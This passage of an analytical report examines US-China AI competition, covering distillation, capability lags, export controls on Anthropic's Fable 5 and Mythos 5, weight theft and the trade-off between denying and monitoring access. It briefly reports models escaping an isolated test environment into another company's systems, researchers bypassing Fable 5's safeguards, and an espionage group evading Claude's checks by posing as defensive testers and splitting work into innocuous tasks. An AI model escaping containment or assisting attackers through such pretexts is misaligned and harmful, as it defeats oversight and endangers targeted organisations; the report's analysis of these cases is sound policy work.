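If a chip shortage also slows a developer's search for better methods, that developer's g is lower and the formula underestimates the lag. Epoch AI points out that having less compute makes it harder to run experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured progress came from changes that help large models more than small ones, above all the move to the transformer. A developer who has only enough compute for small training runs gains less from these changes.

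A shortage can also push developers to use computing power more efficiently. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an analyst at Futurum who credits Chinese developers with a form of attention that needs less computing power. Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each piece of text to all the others. The analyst says Chinese developers made these calculations about ten times simpler because they had less computing power, while American companies initially just used more chips.

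Both effects are probably real, but a better method narrows the gap only until the other side adopts it. If American developers adopt the more efficient form of attention, they save as much compute as the Chinese developers did and still have several times as many chips.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from computing that a competitor has already done. The developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that training one small model from scratch would take 1.2 million hours of chip time, while a distilled version took about 622, almost 2,000 times less. Somebody still has to train the stronger model.

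How much a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs depends on the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model on the outputs of three commercial models. Its score on a test of school mathematics rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% when it was trained only on questions and final answers. On a harder test, it scored 11% after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 12% and 16% after training on the commercial models' reasoning. The small model was tiny by current standards, and a larger one might have learned more.

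A developer can't take the lead through distillation alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that distillation needs an existing stronger model, so it spreads advanced abilities without directly extending them.

In February 2026, American developers reported large-scale copying of their models. LawAI reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it traced to three Chinese developers. Just Security identifies the developers as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It adds that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions.

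In a joint advisory in September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training cost is misleading because it omits the cost of the data. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", according to Osmonbekov.

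The agencies give little evidence of how much the copying helped, and their list of copied models conflicts with the models' release dates. They say that to train R1 and V3, DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's data, those two models came out after mid-2025, months after the original R1 and V3. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not during the period the agencies give.

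Independent writers mostly think the effect is smaller. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges Anthropic counted and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, which leaves very few for DeepSeek. It predicted that those few would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's V4 model. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a practitioner whose company distils models, argues that the copied answers mostly give a model a good starting point. The larger gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write the examples, but distillation is cheaper.

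The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 may be the best evidence that distillation matters. The Business Times attributed the delay partly to American restrictions on distillation. Distillation probably shortens the lag by some months, but a convincing estimate would require comparing two versions of the same large model, one trained with outputs from American models and one without.

### How far behind Chinese models are

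Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Its comparison for 2026 is between open-weight and closed models. The best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, got a larger figure for a single model. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in April 2026 (CAISI 2026). Its method assumes that a model's odds of solving a task depend only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates each model's ability from its test results, then finds when American models reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.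 Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag was only about two months. The two models were almost level in competition mathematics (97% against 100% on one test) but far apart on a private software test (44% against 78%) and on abstract puzzles (46% against 79%). CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, so its figure is more trustworthy.

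The choice of tests also helps explain claims that the gap has nearly vanished. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. A gap of a few per cent can represent many months of progress, especially on tests where all the leading models already score above 90%.

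The lag may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

These lags are all shorter than the 1.9 years in the first example. To catch up in eight months, a developer with an eighth of the computing power would need its effective computing power to grow about 23-fold a year. Better methods (3-fold) and more chips (2.6-fold) together give only about 8-fold, which leaves a factor of almost three unexplained. Distillation could account for some of it, as could faster progress in methods than Ho and colleagues measured, or a decision by Chinese companies to use more of their chips for training instead of serving customers. The published lags may also be too short, because they are based on released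 models and a leading company can have a stronger model that it hasn't released.

The controls may have caused only part of the lag, or none of it. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first chip controls, so it can't show how long the lag was before them. The formula gives a rough idea of their effect. Suppose that without controls China would have had a third of America's computing power instead of an eighth. At the same growth rates, the lag would have been about six months instead of 12, so the controls would have added about six months. If China would have had an eighth even without controls, the controls would have added nothing.

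### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A week after the release, two government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test gave models 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Full success meant taking control of the program. The other test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

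| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best earlier open-weight model) | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 |

The gap on full exploits is too large to be bad luck. If Kimi K3 could complete 7% of them, it would have had only about a 5% chance of failing all 41. The network result is less certain because it rests on only ten attempts. The simulated network also had no defenders and did not penalise the attacker for setting off alarms.

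The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help with an attack than the testers did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the test tasks. The gap in what an attacker can easily use is therefore smaller than the gap in ability.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak exploit results. A White House memorandum in April had argued that distilled models only appear to match the originals "on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cyber abilities of an earlier Z.AI model. Kimi K3's results fit the memorandum's claim better, but a shortage of chips for reinforcement learning could have produced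 the same pattern.

On a wider set of cyber tests, open-weight models' lag behind closed models is getting shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would match the large jump that two American models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 had not matched the best American models by July.

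### Training, wide deployment and a single misuse

A compute shortage delays a developer training a model, because better methods eventually make up for the missing chips. For a service with millions of users, the shortage limits how many copies of the model can run. A country with an eighth of its rival's chips can run about an eighth as many copies of the same model. More efficient software lets both sides run more copies, so the gap doesn't close with time. Newer hardware may widen it. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power. That measure accounts for memory and the connections between chips, and fast memory is what Huawei finds hardest to get.

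Wide deployment matters for some dangers, such as thousands of simultaneous cyberattacks or large numbers of AI agents doing military research. For everyday work, fewer chips and a weaker model may be good enough. Osmonbekov cites a company that measures AI use at work, which found that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost.

A single harmful use needs hardly any computing power once the weights are available. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion weights according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At half a byte each, these weights would fill the memory of about 18 H100s. The November rule on remote access applies only above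 about 760 H100s.

Low prices can also make up for a low success rate. AISI estimated that one full attempt at the same simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model with a 10% success rate has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, which would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price. But early failures against a real network might alert the defenders, and a model that fails once may keep failing for the same reason.

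### Small biological models and scattered training

Some specialised models take little computing to train. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations, a sixtieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. About 760 H100s working at 40% of their top speed could do this in under six weeks. Most such models are used in medicine and basic research, and turning a design into a working organism still takes much more work. But if one did give dangerous help, a chip shortage would hardly delay it. Laboratory skill, materials and data would be more important barriers.

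Developers can also spread training over many sites. Chips normally have to exchange results constantly during training, which is why developers put thousands of them in one building. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer between exchanges, so slower connections are enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that these methods, together with distillation, have made many projects less dependent on large central facilities.

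Spreading the work across several data centres does little to relieve a shortage, because the developer still needs at least as many chips and usually wastes some of their time. It does make the work harder to detect, since ten modest data centres attract less attention than one enormous one. The November rule treats linked data centres as a group, but officials first have to discover that they are linked.

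### Compute thresholds

Several rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set this threshold at 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 and Grok 4 exceeded it but that GPT-5, which scored higher than both, did not. By its estimates, Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored higher than Grok 3, used less than a twentieth of the threshold. A distilled model can fall far below the threshold because the calculation leaves out the computing used to train the model it learned from.

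A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years. To keep covering that ability, a government would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, and the rule would cover more and more ordinary developers. To cover only the leading models, it would have to raise the threshold instead, because those models take more computing each year.

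A lower compute threshold for particular fields can cover models that a general threshold misses, but it also covers a lot of harmless science. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it set the threshold at 10^23, which is low enough to cover models like ESM3. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

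Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that technical thresholds are always imperfect but think they are workable if governments keep revising them. They expect people with bad intentions to get small amounts of unregistered computing power whatever the rules are, but think this probably would not stop governments from controlling the most powerful models, which they consider the most serious danger. That is reasonable for training frontier models, which takes a very large number of chips. It is less reassuring for misuse of a finished model, since they acknowledge that a few chips would be enough to fine-tune or run one in breach of the rules.

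## Controls on model weights and on access to models

Because a few chips can run a finished model, limits on computing power do little to stop its misuse. A developer or a government can instead restrict the model itself. In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to two models that customers were already using, and their developer, Anthropic, withdrew both worldwide for almost three weeks. The little usage data available suggests that most customers kept buying from Anthropic, and that American companies have adopted Chinese models more because of price than because of restrictions.

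### Three kinds of control

A developer can keep a model's weights secret, and a government can require a licence to send them abroad. Either can also limit who may use a hosted model.

| Control | What people lose | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights secret | Running or altering the model themselves | Use the hosted model; download a different one |
| Licensing the export of weights | Lawfully getting a copy in another country | Use the hosted model from abroad; train or download a different one |
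| Restricting access to a hosted model | Using that model at all | Use another company's model; download one; hide who they are |

Secrecy and export licences work only until someone outside has a copy of the weights, because the copy runs without any connection to the developer and nobody can recall it. Smugglers have to bring in every chip, but one leaked set of weights can be copied for everyone who has enough hardware to run it. People who have the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

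A developer can cut off access to a hosted model within hours and easily restore it, but it can exclude particular people only if it knows who its customers are. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the attackers used ordinary commercial accounts and told the model it was doing defensive security tests. They got into only a few of their targets.

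### The weight controls of January 2025

The first US export control on weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), the rule required a licence to export weights trained with more than 10^26 operations to any country, with a presumption of refusal. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could use an exception for most destinations. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with American chip technology.

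It exempted open-weight models, so a developer would have needed a licence to send a model's weights privately to a customer in China, but not to publish the same weights for anyone to download.

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The main obligations had not yet taken effect, so nobody can measure what the rule would have done. It probably would have done little to restrict access at first, because the leading American companies already kept their best weights secret for commercial reasons and foreign customers could have gone on using the hosted models.

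### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

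The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that other public models could find such flaws without any bypass. Anthropic's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code.

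If so, the withdrawal did not remove that particular ability from the world. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official believed the company's response to the problem had damaged the government's trust. Officials may also have feared that a bypass could eventually expose the stronger abilities of Mythos 5, which other models did not have. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

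The legal authority is also disputed. For years the Commerce Department had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. The letter relied on the department already having power over remote access, but a bill before Congress would grant it that power. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

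### Where Anthropic's customers went

The effects of the withdrawal are hard to isolate, even though it was sudden and brief. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models were still available. OpenAI was also limiting its next model to selected partners at the government's request, so customers could not simply switch to an equally new American model. On 16 June, four days after the letter, the Chinese developer Z.AI announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model priced at a tenth of Fable 5's price.

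The most detailed before-and-after figures come from a blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026). It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to models from many companies. The table gives each group's share of the tokens (short pieces of text) that users sent to the models.

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Z.AI (GLM) | Four other Chinese developers |
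|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 (Fable released, then withdrawn) | 20.7% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 (GLM-5.2 released) | 17.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 62.5% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 59.1% |

The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost, but its figures don't really support this. The five Chinese developers together had 67.6% of the traffic in the week of the withdrawal and 65.8% two weeks later, so GLM could have taken its whole gain from the other four.

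The timing also points to the new model rather than the withdrawal. GLM models normally handled about 63 billion tokens a day. In the three days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, they handled between 36 and 50 billion, although two of those days were a weekend. On 16 June, the day Z.AI announced GLM-5.2, the figure jumped to 262 billion. (The daily figures also imply that GLM had between 1% and 2% of the traffic in early June, not zero.)

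Anthropic lost share in a growing market, though its weekly volume on OpenRouter rose from 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week of June, before Fable 5 existed, to about 5.6 trillion in the last. Some developers may have moved to OpenAI, whose share rose by 1.6 percentage points. An analyst quoted in the post described the use of GLM-5.2 as "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers sent it some of their work and kept their other suppliers.

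OpenRouter's users can change models easily, so they probably switch more than most customers do. Payment data from ordinary companies shows no rush to leave Anthropic. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that 43.5% of the American businesses in its data paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 points from June, while OpenAI gained only 0.2 points. According to a press article on the Link mailing list, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the directive, but then rebounded.

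Many customers didn't need Fable 5 even when it was available. A month after its return, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic. Ramp attributes this to the price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's best model.

No public data seems to track individual customers through the suspension, so it is impossible to tell how many waited, used an older Anthropic model or went elsewhere. Ramp's figures also cover only American businesses. The biggest gap in the evidence is how foreigners, the directive's targets, responded.

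### Why American companies use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that these models were already widely used across the economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. The report looks closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. It calls these examples "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so they do not show how common the practice is.

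Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

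Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Spending data therefore misses this kind of use, as would a revenue-based measure of China's market share.

Access restrictions cannot explain most of the move to Chinese models. The committees began their investigation in April, two months before the directive, and American companies could buy American models all year, though Fable 5 was briefly unavailable. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, dates the rapid growth of Chinese open models on OpenRouter to March. *Quantitative Analysis* cites an earlier jump in Chinese models' share of the world market, from 3% to 13%, in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

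The committees name cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models as the reasons. Price alone can lead customers to switch models. When OpenAI cut the price of some models, its share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, according to *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. That 5.3-point gain is larger than the 3.1 points Anthropic lost in June. But list prices can exaggerate the saving, because models differ in how many tokens they use. GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A model that is six times cheaper per token but uses 2.6 times as many tokens is only 2.3 times cheaper for the same job.

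A company that wants to customise a model and run it on its own servers cannot get the weights of the leading closed models, and the committees found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance. Keeping the best American weights secret therefore shifts some demand to Chinese developers. It is unclear how much, because a company that wanted only the lowest price might have chosen the same model. Ramp found that first-time buyers of AI still go to American companies, and that the growth of open models comes from businesses that already spend heavily.

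The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in American phone networks. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removing the models later could take years and cost billions. The comparison is imperfect because replacing a phone mast means buying new equipment, whereas DoorDash's slowest model replacement would take six months. The committees accept that running the models on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

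Reports in July that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models met resistance. A letter on behalf of 179 company founders and members asked for continued access, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing for restrictions, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A ban would mostly affect law-abiding companies, since attackers could still download the weights.

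### The case for restricted release

Only selected partners got access to Mythos 5 because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. An earlier preview found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If the companies that maintain this software get such a model first, they can fix many flaws before attackers have anything comparable. This head start may last several months, since open-weight models recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests, and the open-weight Kimi K3 had not closed the gap in July.

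How much that helps depends on how fast the companies can fix flaws. Suppose the model finds 1,000 serious flaws and attackers get an equally good model five months later. If software makers fix 150 flaws a month, attackers will have 250 left to exploit, or 750 if the rate is only 50 a month. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that models are already finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. A fix also protects only people who install it, and many small organisations run old systems with few security staff.

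Restricted release also limits the number of capable attackers in the meantime, because a criminal group may be able to use a model with Mythos-level abilities but not to train one. Rivals benefit too. China Books Review's *Before parity* points out that China gains when companies patch software used worldwide. It also suggests that the United States could offer China tightly controlled access to Mythos in exchange for restraint, which would be impossible if the weights were published.

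Much of this depends on who the selected users are. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that the US National Security Agency, which is involved with Mythos, both attacks foreign networks and defends American ones. Foreign governments may not see an American list of trusted partners as purely defensive.

The June directive worked against the purpose of restricted release. For two weeks it took Mythos 5 away from the partners using it for defence, while attackers kept whatever other models they had. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order hurt defenders, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes a similar case. The order's main benefit was probably the improved safeguard on Fable 5, though Anthropic might have built it without a worldwide shutdown.

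### Whether allies will turn elsewhere

The main argument against restricting access is that allies will stop relying on a supplier that can cut them off. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might vanish overnight. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI instead, and CEPA writes that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading.

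These are mostly predictions. Anthropic warned investors in October that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but the warning came in a prospectus, which lists harms that might happen. Many countries had also begun to fund national AI programmes before June. About 70% of the projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. So far, the programmes have done more to change which American companies a country depends on than to end its dependence on them.

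Controls on encryption have a longer record than controls on AI models. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and how the government had largely abandoned the controls by 2000. While they lasted, the controls led American companies to sell deliberately weakened versions of their products abroad.

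The encryption case is a good guide to published weights, because encryption software and published weights can both spread at almost no cost. It is a poorer guide to secret weights. A skilled programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but anyone trying to reproduce a leading model from a research paper would have to train it. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run for the largest models to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

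Satellite navigation is closer to a hosted model, since users depend on a service that its owner can switch off. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and has since kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe responded by building its own system, Galileo, while Russia restored its GLONASS network and China developed BeiDou. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Russia and China would probably have wanted independent systems for their armed forces anyway, so Galileo is the better test of whether dependence on a foreign service leads users to build their own. Europe built it despite decades of alliance with the United States.

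The threat of being denied GPS led Europe to build Galileo, but Galileo did not offer its first services until 2016, and European receivers still use GPS alongside it. If AI followed the same course, a restriction would keep most of its effect for a long time.

Allies can download a Chinese open-weight model now, which gives them a faster alternative than GPS users had. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run such models for its government and essential services for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The models would be enough for much routine work, though they would not replace a model like Mythos 5. Countries using them would also depend on China to keep publishing new ones. If Beijing stopped, they could keep the weights they already had, but these would soon fall behind.

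One brief suspension may not persuade allies to accept these burdens, but a second would make their fear of losing access much more credible. Governments that want to be able to restrict access in an emergency therefore have a reason to do it rarely and to publish the conditions in advance.

### Theft of weights

Secrecy also fails if someone steals the weights. The standard reference on preventing such theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research organisation RAND published in 2024. It defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop.

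| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

RAND did not think level 5 was achievable yet, and expected that reaching it would take years and require help from government security agencies. It advised developers to keep fewer copies of their weights, give fewer people access to them and guard against insiders as well as hackers. Selling a model widely makes its weights harder to protect, because every extra place that holds them needs the same protection. Customers use Fable 5, for example, through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own.

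Companies reveal little about how well they meet these standards. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop most criminal groups, but it did not claim to be safe from states that specifically targeted it. That degree of protection roughly matches RAND's level 3.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several models it was testing had escaped an environment it believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. No outsider stole anything, but the incident showed that a leading developer can be wrong about how well it has sealed off its own computers.

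The best-known leaks of weights happened without hacking, after developers had shared the weights with outsiders. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In 2024 an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a version of one of its models. Neither company could get the copies back.

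Other known incidents involved secrets other than model weights. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussions in 2023 but reportedly not into the systems that held its models. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing designs for AI chips and data centres. Zhou (2026) notes in *The China Clause* that Anthropic's prospectus lists cyber threats among its China-related risks, though this is not evidence of a theft.

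This short list is weak evidence that leading weights are safe. A thief copies weights rather than removing them, so the developer may never notice, and a state that stole them would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

A stolen model would save a rival the cost of training it, and without the developer's safeguards it could be more dangerous than the version on sale. But it would be most valuable when new. If Chinese developers are about eight months behind, stealing a model on the day of its release would move them forward roughly eight months, while stealing a year-old model would gain them almost nothing. A rival short of chips would also struggle to offer the stolen model to millions of users. A group planning a single attack would not need to serve many users, so theft is a greater concern for misuse than for commercial competition.

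## What controls hide from overseers

When someone runs a stolen or downloaded model, its developer loses the chance to notice an attack. A supplier knows roughly how much each customer buys, and sometimes what for. A control that ends the sales can also end that knowledge, so a government may have to choose between blocking a sale and monitoring how the product is used.

### Cutting off and watching

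*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two powers that a state gains when money, goods or information pass through a hub under its authority. The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from the network. The panopticon effect is the power to learn from what passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else.

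Governments have used SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, for both surveillance and sanctions. Lawfare recounts that the United States used SWIFT data after the attacks of September 2001 to find organisations that funded terrorists, and that in 2012 the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks. A bank that can't use SWIFT sends no SWIFT messages for analysts to read, although its business partners may still leave traces when they pay others.

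People can also leave a network because they fear either power. Before the First World War, Germany responded to British control of undersea telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless. Farrell and Newman expect states that feel threatened to isolate themselves in the same way, and note that less connected states are less exposed to information gathering.

Rules against money laundering raise a similar problem. They push some financial services out of the regulated system, and researchers have little data on services outside it. This is partly why *Evaluating the Impact of AML/CFT Regulations* (2016) relies on qualitative evidence.

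The choice between denial and monitoring depends partly on the displacement share, D. Suppose 100 attackers use a hosted AI model and its developer stops 40 of them in time, so 60 succeed. If the developer instead shuts out all 100, and 70 of them find an equally good model that nobody monitors, 70 succeed. In general, denial prevents more harm only if

D × h < 1 − s

where h is the harm a displaced attacker does compared with before, and s is the share of attacks that monitoring would have stopped. If the substitute were only half as harmful, denial would win in this example, with the equivalent of 35 successful attacks against 60. The formula leaves out the value of knowing who the attackers are and warning their targets.

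### The 2025 espionage campaign

The Chinese state-linked group that attacked about 30 organisations in 2025 used a hosted model, Anthropic's Claude, for 80–90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group's traffic gave it away. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, sustaining several operations a second, faster than any human operator could. It also fed in far more data than the model wrote back, a sign that the model was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

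A single request revealed much less, because the group had divided the work into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The group also claimed to be testing defences. These tactics worked long enough to let the group launch its campaign, but the sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the campaign in mid-September.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced and banned accounts, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, so monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent all of it. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it would have missed any work the group gave to another company's model.

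The case was unusual in its scale, but Anthropic often finds attackers among its customers. It banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated checks or staff investigations.

### The same attack with downloaded weights

If the group had downloaded a model's weights and run them itself, most of the evidence that Anthropic used would never have reached a developer. The victims would still have had some of it, and a cloud company would have had some if the group had rented its chips.

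| Evidence | Hosted model | Downloaded weights, rented chips | Downloaded weights, own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | Developer | Normally only the attacker | Only the attacker |
| Speed and volume of work | Developer | Cloud company, from chip use and network traffic | Only the attacker |
| Account and payment details | Developer | Cloud company | Chip seller, at the time of purchase |
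| Links between the 30 targets | Developer | Victims who compare notes; perhaps the cloud company | Victims who compare notes |
| Scans, logins and copied files | Victims | Victims | Victims |

Victims may be able to detect many attacks from their own evidence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The 2025 group also relied mostly on well-known, freely available tools, which defenders can learn to recognise. But each victim has evidence only of the attack on itself, while Anthropic could connect all 30 and warn organisations that had noticed nothing.

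That evidence may also become harder to find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that used AI to check whether security products had recognised its malicious software. If they had, AI agents altered the software until the products no longer recognised it.

A chip seller would learn very little from a purchase, because even a large open-weight model needs so few chips that the order looks like any other company's. Renting that many chips falls far below the limit in the November 2026 rule.

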